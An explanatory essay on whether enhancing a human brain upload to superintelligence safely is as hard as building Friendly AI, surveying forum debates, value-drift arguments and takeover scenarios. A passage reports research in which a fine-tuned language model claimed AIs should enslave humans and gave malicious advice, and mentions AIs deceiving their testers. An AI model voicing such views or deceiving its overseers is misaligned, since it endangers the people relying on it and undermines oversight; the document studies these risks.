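# Are safe brain uploads as hard as Friendly AI?

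## Uploading, Friendly AI and how the question arose

Whole brain emulation, or uploading, is a proposed technology for copying the workings of a person's brain into a computer program. Since the late 1990s, people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI have argued over whether such copies would be a safer route to superintelligence than AI written from scratch. Some hold that turning a human upload into a safe superintelligence is as hard as building a safe superintelligent AI from scratch. Others reply that an upload starts with human values, and that people can wait to improve it until somebody knows how to do so safely. Nobody has uploaded a human yet. Much of the argument took place on a mailing list, in forum threads and in talks, and different writers used its terms differently.

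### What an upload is

An upload is a program that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. In the talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, which presented joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon described a copy so exact that it has your behaviour, your goals and your voice when it speaks in a simulated world.

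Making an upload would take three steps. First, technicians would scan the brain. In the method writers usually imagine, they preserve it, slice it very thinly and image each layer, which destroys the original. Second, computational neuroscientists would turn the images into a model that a computer can run. They would have to supply the rules for how each neuron responds to its inputs, because images of the wiring do not show this. Third, a computer would run the model, with a simulated body and surroundings for it to sense and act in. Nobody knows how detailed the model must be. In their 2008 roadmap, which Salamon recommends to her audience, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimate that it would need 10^18 operations a second if a network of spiking neurons is enough, and 10^43 if it has to follow single molecules. Salamon guessed that the neuroscience would cause the longest delay, rather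 than the scanning or the hardware.

An upload has to be a close copy of a particular person's brain. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of notes for an online discussion of AI and uploads, contrasts a close copy with neuromorphic AI, which takes only a few key insights from brains and might be very unlike a human.

Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* describes two advantages that come from the change of medium alone. An upload on faster hardware may think much faster than a biological human, and its owner may be able to copy it like any other file, turning one brain into a large population of fast thinkers. Subjective time is time as the upload experiences it, and it equals calendar time multiplied by the speed-up, so an upload running at 50 times human speed experiences 50 subjective years in one calendar year. Salamon applied this to an arms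 race. She said that the United States was four years ahead of the next country in building the nuclear bomb, and that a project with the same lead and uploads running at a thousand times human speed would have four thousand subjective years to work on safety before its rival caught up.

Backups are the other immediate gain. An upload could save a copy of itself when it was most productive and go back to that copy when its mood or views changed. Salamon also noticed that backups could be abused, since whoever controls the hardware could restart a person repeatedly to keep that person's goals from changing.

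None of this makes the upload more intelligent. At a thousand times human speed, it does nearly three years of thinking in a day, but it is still the same person thinking. Engineers could run the upload without understanding it, because they could simulate each part of the brain without knowing what the parts do together. The upload would know no more about its own workings than the original person did. Salamon called the brain "spaghetti code", programmers' slang for a program so tangled that nobody can safely change one piece of it. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, treats scanning a brain, loading the result into a computer and enhancing it as successive steps. Enhancement here means a change to the emulated mind itself that makes it more capable. An upload without such a change is unenhanced, however fast it runs and however many copies exist. A superintelligent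 upload is one that somebody, perhaps the upload itself, has altered until it far exceeds any human in ability and can improve itself further.

### Friendly AI and why nearly right goals seemed fatal

Friendly AI is an older term for a fully aligned superintelligence, meaning a superintelligent AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay that way as it improves itself. "Friendly" is used in a technical sense and doesn't refer to a pleasant manner. The term was coined by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute in California (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute).

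The goals must stay good because an AI might improve its own design, and the improved version might improve it again, a process called recursive self-improvement. The *Superintelligence Reading Group* notes call a modest system that could start this process a "seed AI" and the hypothetical rapid rise that follows an "intelligence explosion". Salamon argued that if human researchers are clever enough to design an AI that does research as well as they do, that AI can use the same skill to improve itself, and may soon leave the human range. Not everyone was convinced. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on such questions, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that sets of tools that help improve other tools do sometimes advance together in a burst, but that these bursts usually run out quickly.

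Salamon argued that an intelligence explosion would be dangerous because an intelligence with goals rearranges the world to suit them, and a greater intelligence rearranges it more deeply, as the progress from chipped stones to laptops shows. People can live only within a narrow range of physical conditions, so most changes on a very large scale would kill them. Even a goal that isn't hostile could lead to such changes if it leaves out something people need. Salamon compared the designer's task to threading a needle, because few possible goals would be safe. Values already differ starkly between animal species, and the full range of possible values seems to be far larger.

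Much of the upload dispute depends on this premise. If people could live comfortably under a superintelligence with nearly right goals, then an enhanced upload whose values had shifted slightly would not be a catastrophe, and it would hardly matter whether making a perfectly safe upload was as hard as Friendly AI.

### From a mailing list to "Hedging our Bets"

In March 1999, Billy Brown asked a mailing list why anyone was so worried about a human upload. Yudkowsky (1999) answered in *Upgrading*, "Well, we aren't." His main reason was that uploading needs such advanced hardware and software that, before it became possible, a single person in a laboratory could already use the same technology to write a seed AI or destroy the world.

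Brown had argued that a lone upload would struggle to improve its brain, because the brain is a mass of interconnected neural nets, and that many other uploads would exist by the time it managed a first crude modification. Yudkowsky thought the task was even harder than Brown supposed, and compared studying the brain's low-level algorithms to trying to grasp the spirit of a painting pixel by pixel. But he disagreed that other uploads would exist by then. He argued that computers have more processing power relative to their memory than brains do, so a machine with enough memory to hold a brain could run it much faster than biology does. The first upload would therefore live through "days per second, or even years per second". A rate of one day per second is a speed-up of 86,400 times, and one year per second is about 31 million times.

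He also sketched how he would enhance himself. He would first decode the connections between the brain's modules, which were probably simpler than the modules, and then reprogram the visual cortex to model neurons instead of light. He would use this new sense for neural machinery to find parts of the brain that work by searching through possibilities, and give them more power. He would keep backups and operate on a duplicate. He did not ask in the message whether the duplicate would still want what he wanted, which became the central question in the later argument.

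Uploads came up again in the 2008 debate. One chapter is titled "Emulations Go Foom" ("foom" is slang for an intelligence explosion), and another, by Shulman, is about brain emulation and hard takeoff, a rise to superintelligence too fast for anyone to intervene.

The proposal that uploads could be a shortcut to a friendly outcome appeared on 1 March 2010 on LessWrong, a forum that then hosted much of the discussion of AI risk. In *Hedging our Bets* (2010), the user inklesspen argued that Friendly AI might be so much harder than unfriendly AI that nobody would finish it in time, but that the world already contains many fairly stable and sane intelligences. If some of them were uploaded, they could work faster, design better computers and bring about the same transformation as a purpose-built AI. The take-off would probably be slower, which inklesspen counted as an advantage because people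 would have a better chance of stopping it if it went wrong.

The post then compares two worlds. In World A, the best scientists build an AI they believe is Friendly, examine it as well as they can and connect it to the Internet. In World B, people upload a thousand of their best engineers, physicists, psychologists, philosophers and businessmen. If a few of these turn out to be sociopaths, the others can stop them. The public also understands the danger of a sociopath with too much power, but has little hope of judging a proof of Friendliness. inklesspen conceded that a cruel human might cause more suffering than an indifferent machine.

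World B is attractive mostly because the people in it are still people. Yet inklesspen also wanted these uploads to become "the self-improving intelligences" that shape the future, and the reasons for trusting a thousand familiar minds do not obviously apply to whatever those minds turn themselves into. Commenters raised this problem. One asked why a superintelligence that began as a human copy should be any safer than an artificial one, when it might no longer resemble its original. Another remarked that power corrupts humans in particular. The objection closest to the later claim that the two problems are equally hard was that nobody can raise uploads' intelligence step by step without disturbing their preferences, so they could not be expected to become Friendly AIs without the same theory needed to build one from scratch.

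### Wanting uploads first without trusting them to solve the problem

In the same thread, however, a commenter who had recently spoken on emulation at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre in Oxford, reported that people there and at the Singularity Institute agreed it would probably be better for brain emulations to arrive before AI. According to a later account of the workshops that followed one of the Singularity Institute's annual conferences, "literally everyone wished that uploads could come before AGIs" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with the full range of human abilities). So the people most convinced that Friendly AI was necessary also hoped for uploads, though some of them denied that uploads would remove the need for it.

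The two attitudes are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. The 2010 commenter compared uploads with an AI whose builders had chosen the easiest design rather than the safest. To the commenter, a singleton (a single decision-making power that can prevent rivals from arising) seemed more likely to go well with emulated humans in charge than with such an AI. That comparison did not include a Friendly AI, so one can think uploads much better than a carelessly designed AI and still think that an upload on its way to superintelligence needs everything a Friendly AI needs.

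Salamon makes the same point in her talk with a map of possible futures. Totalitarianism, extinction, and an intelligence explosion, whether controlled or uncontrolled, are stable states on her map, while emulation and business as usual are unstable. If human researchers can design an AGI, simulated humans can design it faster, so a world with uploads moves on to AGI unless research stops permanently. She thought uploads probably improved the odds that this transition goes well. Shulman was more divided. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes the prospect of groups of copies ready to sacrifice themselves for the group, which could make it easier to override human values but could also help solve problems of global coordination.

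Whether uploads are desirable is also a separate question from whether to fund work on them. The 2010 commenter thought it much less clear that hastening emulation was the best use of effort, partly because the scanning and neuroscience might produce powerful neuromorphic AI well before anyone had an upload. Another reader observed that quite a few people already worked on emulation and very few on Friendly AI, so an extra dollar would do more for Friendly AI. All this is weak evidence of expert opinion, since it consists of informal reports of what colleagues thought, and the first report described the agreement as holding only "unstably in the face of further analysis".

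### The debate from 2013 on

The comparison with Friendly AI took a different form in a 2013 LessWrong thread. A reader asked why people did not treat uploads as a certain disaster, and imagined trillions of them living a million times faster than humans, so that a thousand subjective years would pass between the end of the evening shift and the start of the morning one. The reader argued that only a regulator that never made a mistake could keep order in such a world, and that designing one seemed "just as hard as FAI". One reply reported a view that a friendly upload is harder to achieve than a friendly AI, because one can at least design an AI. Another listed separate causes of the danger and offered a remedy for each.

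The 2010 objection was about what happens to a mind when it is enhanced, while the 2013 reader worried mainly about governing large numbers of minds at once. Both concerns involve comparing uploads with Friendly AI, but answering one doesn't necessarily answer the other. The strongest wording of the claim, that a safe superintelligent upload is exactly as hard to create as a Friendly AI, has no known original source.

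Eckersley and Sandberg (2013) brought the question to an academic journal the same year in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* The worry could still look groundless to people outside the field. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, gwern (2013) wrote that emulations are often thought untrustworthy enough to be an existential risk, and a reader on the technology forum Hacker News complained that the whole essay rested on that sentence, with no real rationale given for it.

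The hope has since returned in a narrower form. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses a plan that its proposer thought might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. The uploads would do alignment research at high speed, which is less demanding than becoming superintelligent. The old reservation has also returned. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that finished emulations would probably be worth the risk in a world that already faces AGI, but objects to the research needed to build them, because it would produce a partial understanding of the brain that AI developers could use before any emulation was finished.

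## What the claim of equal difficulty says

One side in this debate holds the equivalence claim, that a safe superintelligent upload is as hard to make as a Friendly AI from scratch. The other holds the separability claim, that somebody who starts from an upload can avoid part of the difficulty, postpone it or solve it by other means. People in the debate have used "upload" for three quite different things, and "as hard as" has at least four meanings, so two people who agree about uploads can easily disagree about the equivalence claim because they read its words differently.

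### Which upload

An unenhanced upload running at human speed is the least worrying of the three. A faithful copy is about as dangerous as the person it copies. One forum commenter asked what could go wrong if researchers kept such an upload in a sealed computer, didn't let it operate on its own brain and ran its neurons no faster than biological ones. If the upload turned out badly, they could switch it off, improve the scan and try again. The builders of a superintelligence may not get a second try, so hardly anyone thinks making this kind of upload safe is as hard as making a superintelligence safe.

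In a 2024 forum thread, *How much would it cost and how useful would an upload be?*, one participant wrote that an upload that behaves like a human is "aligned by definition". Another objected that the emulation would contain errors, that it would live through thousands or even millions of years, and that people would patch its neurons to improve its performance, so the result would be a superintelligence. Both could be right, because the upload described in the objection might no longer behave like a human.

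Running an upload faster or copying it increases its power without altering its mind. Scientific American warns that humanity probably couldn't keep up with a large population of very fast uploads. The case for equal difficulty here is the 2013 reader's argument about a flawless regulator. The reader assumed trillions of uploads running at a million times human speed.

That argument depends heavily on its numbers, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, gives much smaller ones. A simulation has to update every neuron for each tenth of a millisecond of simulated time. At five times human speed, it has 20 microseconds for each update. The calculation takes about 11 of these, leaving some time for the chips to exchange results. At ten times human speed, it would have only 10 microseconds, too few for the calculation. The memo's central estimate is that one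 upload would occupy 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so all the AI hardware projected for the end of 2027 could run about 5,000 uploads, closer to the population of a university than to a civilisation of trillions. These are rough estimates, made with the help of an AI model, and they assume roughly present-day hardware. The limits could be very different if uploads arrive in the 2040s.

The claim of equal difficulty is strongest for a superintelligent upload. This is the only case that involves changing the mind itself, so it is the only one where the two projects face the same problem of making a mind far more capable without value drift (a change in its aims that its earlier self would not endorse).

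People often confuse these cases. In a forum exchange about plans to make uploads, one defender described an upload running ten times faster than a person as modestly superintelligent, and as a weak technical solution to the alignment problem. But that upload is unenhanced, so the defender could be right and the equivalence claim could still be true. The same goes for *First human upload as AI Nanny*, which presents a human upload as an intrinsically safe form of AI and a way to escape the alignment problem. The paper treats such an upload as safe against an intelligence explosion, though it allows for many other failures. This is an argument for stopping before superintelligence, and it doesn't show that a superintelligent upload would be easier to make safe than an AI.

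There are two ways to answer the equivalence claim. One is to argue that it is false because enhancing an upload safely is easier than building a Friendly AI. The other is to accept it but argue that nobody has to enhance an upload until much later, if ever.

### What "as hard as" could mean

In computing, people usually compare the difficulty of problems by reduction. Problem A reduces to problem B if a method for solving B, plus a little extra work, gives a method for solving A. Take multiplication and squaring. A machine that can multiply can obviously square. A machine that can only square, add, subtract and halve can also multiply, because

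xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²) / 2.

To multiply 7 by 5, the machine calculates 12² − 7² − 5² = 70 and halves it to get 35. Three squarings and some easy steps can replace one multiplication, so neither operation is much harder than the other. Many reductions work in only one direction. For example, sorting a list reveals its largest entry, but finding that entry leaves the rest of the list unsorted.

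The words "from scratch" in the equivalence claim rule out using a finished superintelligence of one kind to produce the other. Without that restriction, the two problems reduce to each other trivially, because a Friendly AI could safely enhance an upload and a safe superintelligent upload could write a Friendly AI. This would be true even if uploads were by far the easier route, since the best way to get a Friendly AI would then be to make the upload first and have it write the AI. For the reduction to be informative, the method for one project has to carry over to the other without a finished superintelligence's help.

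It is much less clear that the methods carry over. A theory of how to write goals into a cleanly designed program, and keep them there, might not help anyone find the goals in what Salamon called the brain's "spaghetti code". It is also doubtful that a method for making uploads safe would help anyone build a Friendly AI. Suppose a team enhanced an upload in small steps, and the unaltered original interviewed each altered copy and rejected any it didn't trust. If this worked, which is far from certain, the team would have a safe superintelligent upload. But it still wouldn't know how to build a Friendly AI from scratch, because its method needs a trustworthy person to start with.

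In the 2010 objection, "as hard as" instead means that both projects lack the same piece of theory. That theory would concern exact preference, the complete standard by which a person would judge outcomes on full reflection, as distinct from what they like or wish for now.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) separates value specification, which means getting an AI to work towards the right goals, from reliability, which means getting it to keep pursuing those goals, for instance when it modifies itself. An upload seems to come with most of the answer to value specification, because the person's values are somewhere in the copied brain, but it doesn't come with an answer to reliability. On this view, safe uploading and Friendly AI share only part of the missing theory. The 2010 commenter would not have accepted the split, and argued that we can't hold constant something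 we don't understand. If that is right, a team that can't specify a person's values also can't tell whether an enhancement has preserved them, and starting with those values in the copied brain helps much less than it seems to.

It is also possible that neither project needs the theory. In the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, the essayist called reflective stability more or less necessary for solving alignment. An agent is reflectively stable if it keeps its goals even when it has the power to change them. A critic asked readers to imagine a universe in which superintelligence was impossible. People would still hand the world on to the next generation and try to make that go well, and they wouldn't consider it a failure that they hadn't solved reflective stability for future humans. The critic thought that we should judge an AI with a good disposition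 in the same way. If so, it wouldn't matter if both projects lacked the theory. The challenge is fair, but the analogy is weaker for enhancement, because earlier generations could not rewrite their own brains and a superintelligent upload could.

"As hard as" might also mean that the two projects take equal work, measured in money or in years of research. That would be a strange coincidence, because an upload project has large costs that an AI project doesn't. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that scanning one human brain in a year would take 16,000 microscopes and at least a thousand full-time laboratory workers. The totals could still be close if the shared theory were much harder than everything else. If the theory took a hundred years and making the upload took ten, the projects would take 110 and 100 years, and the difference would hardly matter. Someone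 who expects the theory to take a decade doesn't have this reason to call the work equal.

Finally, the phrase could mean that both projects are equally likely to end in catastrophe. This doesn't follow from the fact that both lack the same theory, because the risk also depends on whether a team can wait for the theory before going further. A team with an unenhanced upload might be able to leave it as it is while people work on the theory. A company that makes each version of its AI more capable than the last seems to run a greater risk, although it could also choose to stop. It's unclear whether the upload team could really wait if rivals were about to go ahead without the theory.

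This difference divided the 2010 commenters, though they did not name it. One side argued that any drift away from exact preference would be a loss, and that nobody could rule out such drift without a theory of preference. A defender of uploads agreed that Friendly AI would be better if both were available, and that uploading came with no guarantee. But the defender asked how likely uploads were to go wrong and how long each technology would take to develop, because a theory that came too late would be no use. An opponent eventually concluded that their real disagreement was over how likely people were to use uploads safely for work on Friendly AI instead of creating new dangers with them.

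### Designed AI and trained AI

The early debate compared uploads with an AI whose designers would work out a theory of goals, write the goals into the program and understand why the goals would last. As late as 2018, Everitt and colleagues wrote that if we want an AGI to pursue goals we approve of, we had better design it that way. The 2013 reply that a friendly AI is easier because people can design it assumed this kind of AI. Another forum writer remarked that an aeroplane is not a scanned bird, and expected engineered machines to be easier to configure and control than copies of a brain that nobody understands.

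Even then, a commenter in the 2010 thread pointed out that AI designers would be tempted to trade safety for speed, whereas an emulation that works at all should have roughly the motives its makers want. People might therefore design an unsafe AI even if they could design a safe one.

Today's leading AI systems are trained networks. A large language model, which learns from enormous amounts of text, starts as a network of billions of adjustable numbers. Training changes the numbers until the network predicts text well, and further training rewards the behaviour that the developers want. Nobody writes down the finished system's goals, so researchers have to infer them from its behaviour and from what they can make out of its internal workings. The old argument that people can design an AI doesn't apply to a system like this, which resembles a brain in that respect.

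Some writers have concluded that uploads now look better by comparison. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, the discussion's organiser thought it plausible that an upload would have a better guarantee of alignment than a language model. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes a true upload as "in a sense" an aligned or mostly aligned AGI. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) offers a faster copy of a person as proof that a more capable agent can be almost perfectly aligned with a less capable one, though the copy might turn against the original if forced to work constantly for no reward. The copy's advantage is speed, so even if the proof succeeds, it doesn't show that alignment would survive enhancement.

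Others don't think that training has made uploads the better choice. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that researchers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside an upload, and will have put far more effort into aligning and testing it. Small chemical changes already alter people's personalities, and making somebody much smarter is a far larger change. The writer expects its effects to be harder to interpret than those of changes to a synthetic system whose architecture the developers control. This argument is similar to the 2013 one but weaker, because controlling a system's architecture is much less than writing down its goals. The point about visibility isn't decisive either, because an upload would also be a program, and researchers could record its internal states. The stronger part of the argument is that researchers will have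 had years of practice on language models and none on uploads.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but was speaking only for himself, questioned the standard of comparison in a talk in December 2025. He was responding to the argument in Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training will produce AIs with strange, alien drives, and that the world these AIs would like best would be worthless to humans. Carlsmith found alien motives plausible but not certain, since AIs learn from human writing and pick up human concepts such as goodness. He thought the argument was a new version of an older one, in which an AI becomes an all-powerful dictator and so needs exactly the right values. He wouldn't trust a human in that position either. He wants developers to aim for AIs that follow instructions safely and help people handle what comes next.

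If we lower the standard for AI in this way, we have to lower it for uploads as well. A safe assistant is not a Friendly AI, just as a trustworthy unenhanced upload is not a safe superintelligent one. Comparing a language model with an ordinary upload may matter a great deal for deciding what to build, but the result doesn't determine whether the equivalence claim is true. The definition of Friendly AI doesn't specify a method, so a trained superintelligence would qualify if its goals were good and stayed good. "From scratch" then means only that nobody started with a copy of a particular person.

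Training may also change which theory is missing. Carlsmith thinks that, once developers have ruled out AIs that deliberately deceive their testers, the main task is to learn how a trained AI's behaviour carries over to new situations. He illustrates one precaution with an upload. Before putting an emulated person in a high-stakes position, you would get to know him well, and you wouldn't give him a strange intelligence-enhancing drug just as he started, because you would no longer be dealing with the mind you had tested. The same problem arises when a developer replaces a tested AI with a much more capable one. Uploads and trained AIs may therefore still share a gap in theory, but experiments might be able to narrow it, whereas the 2010 commenters expected to need a formal account of preference.

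The table compares each of the three kinds of upload with Friendly AI, achieved by any method, under each of the four meanings of "as hard as". "Disputed" means the two sides disagree.

| Kind of upload | A method for one gives a method for the other | Both lack the same theory | Equal work | Equal odds of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unenhanced, at human speed | Hardly anyone claims this | Hardly anyone claims this | Hardly anyone claims this | Hardly anyone claims this if the copy is faithful |
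| Accelerated and copied | Rarely claimed | Disputed: does keeping order among uploads require a Friendly AI? | Rarely claimed | Disputed: how many uploads, how fast, and under whose control? |
| Superintelligent | Disputed: would either method work without the other's starting point? | Disputed: can anyone preserve values without first specifying them? | Disputed: is the shared theory harder than everything else together? | Disputed: can people leave uploads unenhanced until the theory exists? |

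## Why enhancing an upload may need the theory that Friendly AI needs

The fullest argument for the equivalence claim comes from a commenter in the 2010 LessWrong thread, who objected that nobody can make uploads much more intelligent without disturbing their preferences until there is a good theory of preference. The commenter thought that uploads would be as crazy as other people, and that this craziness is why the world faces such risks. Whoever ran the uploads could leave them almost unimproved until the theory arrived, or improve them and accept value drift. A drifting upload might eventually become sane enough to stop the drift and protect its values, but by then they would no longer be human values, and the result would be a "not-quite-Friendly AI".

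The argument has four premises:

- Enhancing a mind alters the machinery that holds its values.
- Nobody can hold fixed something that they can't define.
- Drift doesn't correct itself, because the changed mind no longer wants the old values.
- Small losses of value matter a great deal.

If all four are true, nobody can safely enhance an upload very far without the theory that people in 2010 expected a Friendly AI to need. The argument fails if any are false.

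### What exact preference is

The commenter used "preference" to mean exact preference, which can be pictured as the set of goals a person would judge best to give an extremely powerful AI if they knew more and had thought everything through. It also determines what the person's likes and wishes should be and how they should change. A defender of uploads had suggested the term "exact preference", complaining that "preference" doesn't normally mean this, and proposed "complex preference" for the messy, changeable wishes people actually have.

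Exact preference never changes, but the commenter denied that this would freeze morality, because a fixed standard can require people to go on learning and to change their minds in some ways and not in others. For example, a woman may always have thought that the right punishment for a crime depends on what punishment does to people. Her opinions about prisons may change completely as she reads the research, while the standard behind them stays the same. She needn't know in advance what she will conclude, just as a programmer often can't predict what a program will do, even though its text stays the same while it runs.

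The defender doubted that people have a core of exact preferences to find. Introspection changes a person, perhaps including her deepest preferences, and her reasons for wanting things may be circular. If so, she might reach quite different final views depending on which books she read first. This would be awkward for designers who planned to write the one correct standard into an AI. It might help an upload, because an enhancement would only have to keep her within the range of views she could have reached by ordinary reflection. But she could still leave that range, and nobody knows where its limits are.

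### Why a change to one part of a brain may spread

Yudkowsky (1996), in *Algernon's Law*, proposed that any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage. If a simple change made people much cleverer without drawbacks, it would probably have evolved already, so we should expect such a change to have hidden drawbacks. Bostrom later suggested a similar test for drugs and other enhancements.

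In January 2009 Yudkowsky published an essay explaining in more detail how enhancement might have harmful side effects. It draws on Terrence Deacon's book *The Symbolic Species*, which argues that the growth of the frontal cortex relative to the rest of the brain was overwhelmingly important in human evolution. Yudkowsky used the example of Williams syndrome, in which a stretch of chromosome 7 is missing, to question whether enlarging the frontal cortex further would make people cleverer still. People with the syndrome often speak early and have large vocabularies, but some never learn basic arithmetic. As children they are extremely sociable and lack the ordinary fear of strangers.

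According to Deacon, the frontal cortex in people with the syndrome has stayed the same size while the back of the brain has shrunk, so signals from the front dominate more often than they should. The shrunken region handles shapes, which explains why these people can't solve simple problems about shapes. The signals from the front include social emotions, which may be why they find other people so interesting.

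The imbalance seems to affect what these people want as well as what they can do. So if Deacon is right, an engineer who adjusts the relative strength of two brain regions to improve reasoning may also change how the upload feels about other people.

More generally, Yudkowsky argued that evolution tested each part of the brain only alongside the other parts as they are. The brain evolved to tolerate some kinds of damage that happen often, such as the loss of a single neuron, but it had no chance to adapt to a frontal cortex twice the usual size. He took psychosis as a sign of how little the brain tolerates, since a subtle imbalance in a neurotransmitter (a chemical that carries signals between neurons) may be enough to cause it. Several enhancements in a row would be worse than one, because each would reduce the brain's tolerance for the next.

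Readers of the essay found weak points. One wrote that people with Williams syndrome make characteristic grammatical errors and learn new languages no faster than anyone else, so their gift for language is partly an illusion. Another suggested that they talk well because talking is the one mental skill they can practise, but later agreed that practice wouldn't explain why they don't fear strangers. A third pointed to research that treats robustness as a basic property of living systems, and added that a robust brain would also resist deliberate improvement.

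The objections to Algernon's Law are stronger. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and in the Stone Age a bigger brain also required finding more food. An upload has neither problem. Evolution also selected for having children in a hunter-gatherer band, not for research ability. It may well have rejected some enhancements for reasons that no longer apply. These objections show that such enhancements could make an upload cleverer, but not that they would leave its motives unchanged.

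One commenter proposed adding neurons everywhere in the same proportion, which would avoid the imbalance that Deacon described, and then trying different relative sizes for the regions. The second stage would bring the imbalance back. In another thread, someone argued that people become more intelligent all the time by learning, and that some brain regions change size as they do. Someone else replied that learning doesn't make anyone dramatically more intelligent. Both seem right, which suggests that the premise is weakest for slow changes of a kind that brains already undergo. It is much more plausible for the changes that would turn a person into a superintelligence.

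### Yudkowsky's two routes

Yudkowsky (2008) had already made some of these points in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He considered the proposal that, before anyone builds an AI, people should scan humans into computers and upgrade them "slowly but surely" until they are super-smart. He compared this to building a Boeing 747 by scaling up a bird. It might be possible eventually, but it would be easier to build the aeroplane first and have it, metaphorically, upgrade the bird. Someone who doesn't understand flight can't avoid having to learn aerodynamics by starting with a bird, because enlarging the bird requires the same understanding.

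The comparison supports the equivalence claim only if increasing intelligence breaks values the way increasing size breaks flight. A bird scaled up to the size of a 747 can't fly, however carefully the scaling is done, because its weight grows faster than the lift from its wings. Nobody has shown that a similar law prevents kindness from surviving an increase in intelligence. People already differ a lot in intelligence, and the most intelligent don't seem to want alien things.

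Most of that passage in the chapter is about timing. Yudkowsky expected that anyone able to scan a brain would have more computing power, and probably much better cognitive science, than AI requires. So far he has been right that AI would come first. On safety, he thought the danger of insanity grows as a mind moves away from the brain's natural design, and that an insane augmented human might be clever enough to build a self-improving AI. But he granted that a nice human starts out with all the moral complexity that an AI's designers would have to supply, and said he was not strongly confident that Friendly AI was easier or safer than augmenting people.

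The 2009 essay compares the two routes. In the first, programmers build an orderly AI that can upgrade itself repeatedly and be sure each time that the upgrade is correct. This AI then enhances humans, and when it changes one part of a brain, it also adjusts the five parts that depend on that one and the twenty that depend on those five. In the second, people enhance themselves without fully understanding what they are doing, and return to a backup when a change turns out badly. Yudkowsky described this as a race to become clever enough to modify oneself skillfully before the accumulated damage catches up. Some kinds of madness might take a while to appear, and people might not notice their goals shifting slightly with each change.

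He concluded that growing into something greater than human is about as hard as designing a new intelligent species, or harder, because the work has to start from an existing design. This comes close to the equivalence claim. But he conceded that human upgrading has some chance of succeeding by trial and error, whereas AI requires extremely precise knowledge. If so, the two projects don't need the same theory, though an upload project without it would be an enormous gamble.

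He has since become more hopeful about making people smarter. According to *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025), he now suggests human intelligence amplification as a main way to avoid being killed by AGI, assuming that people have managed to delay AGI for a while. A reader of *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* raised the old objection that it isn't obvious how to increase intelligence while keeping preferences the same, and that this is no less true of humans. The objection is fair, but people somewhat smarter than the smartest alive today would still be far short of superintelligence, so one can support amplification and still accept the 2010 argument.

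### Evidence that small changes alter motives

One reader of the 2009 essay found that the antidepressant Lexapro greatly improved his energy and mood. It also made him prone to pointless arguments, and he doubted he would have noticed the extra stubbornness if he had been less introspective.

Better evidence comes from Parkinson's disease, which doctors often treat with dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate the neurotransmitter dopamine. *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease* (Weintraub et al., 2010) examined 3,090 patients at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada, and found compulsive gambling, buying or sexual behaviour, or binge eating, in 13.6% of them. The rate was 17.1% among patients taking a dopamine agonist and 6.9% among the others. A survey taken at one point in time can't prove that the drugs caused the behaviour, but the behaviour often fades after doctors reduce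 the dose, which suggests that the drugs were responsible.

So a drug meant to help people move can give some of them a new and powerful motive. However, more than four in five patients on the drugs had none of these disorders, and the drugs aren't meant to raise intelligence. It's also unclear whether exact preference changes in such cases. A man who gambles every night and hates himself for it may still, on reflection, want exactly what he wanted before. The same conflict would still be frightening in a superintelligence, because its actions would depend on which motive was stronger.

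Some experiments on language models offer a looser analogy. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. When users asked the resulting model about subjects unrelated to code, it sometimes claimed that AIs should enslave humans or gave malicious advice. It did so in about 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions, and the original model did so in none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The code was just as insecure in both cases, so the damage seems to have come from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

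Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, traced much of the effect to a pattern in the network's internal activity that they associated with a toxic character. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored the good behaviour.

A narrow change to an upload might likewise have broad effects that nobody intended. The cases differ, because a language model isn't a brain, and this training rewarded bad conduct, whereas someone enhancing an upload would be trying to improve its reasoning. The researchers found and reversed the change without a theory of human preference, which is encouraging for defenders of uploads. They could do so partly because the altered model's answers to their questions revealed the change.

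### Keeping something fixed without defining it

People preserve many things that they can't define. A surgeon who removes a tumour near the language areas of the brain may keep the patient awake and talking, and stop if the patient starts to stumble over words. The surgeon has no complete theory of language and doesn't need one, because there is a quick test of whether it still works. Uploading would be another example, since a faithful copy would keep a person's values even if nobody could say what they were.

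The 2010 commenter's reply to this sort of example was that we recognise our values by rules of thumb, which break easily when new possibilities put us in unfamiliar situations. The surgeon can test the same ability that the patient will use later, but there is no such test for what an enhanced upload would do with the power to remake the world. A kind answer in an interview is evidence about how the upload behaves in interviews, and it might behave differently with that power.

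Another participant in the thread granted that the human mind may happen to allow large increases in intelligence that hardly affect preference. But without a formal theory of preference, they argued, we can't be confident that any particular intervention is of this kind, and if we had the theory, there would be better uses for it, presumably building a Friendly AI directly.

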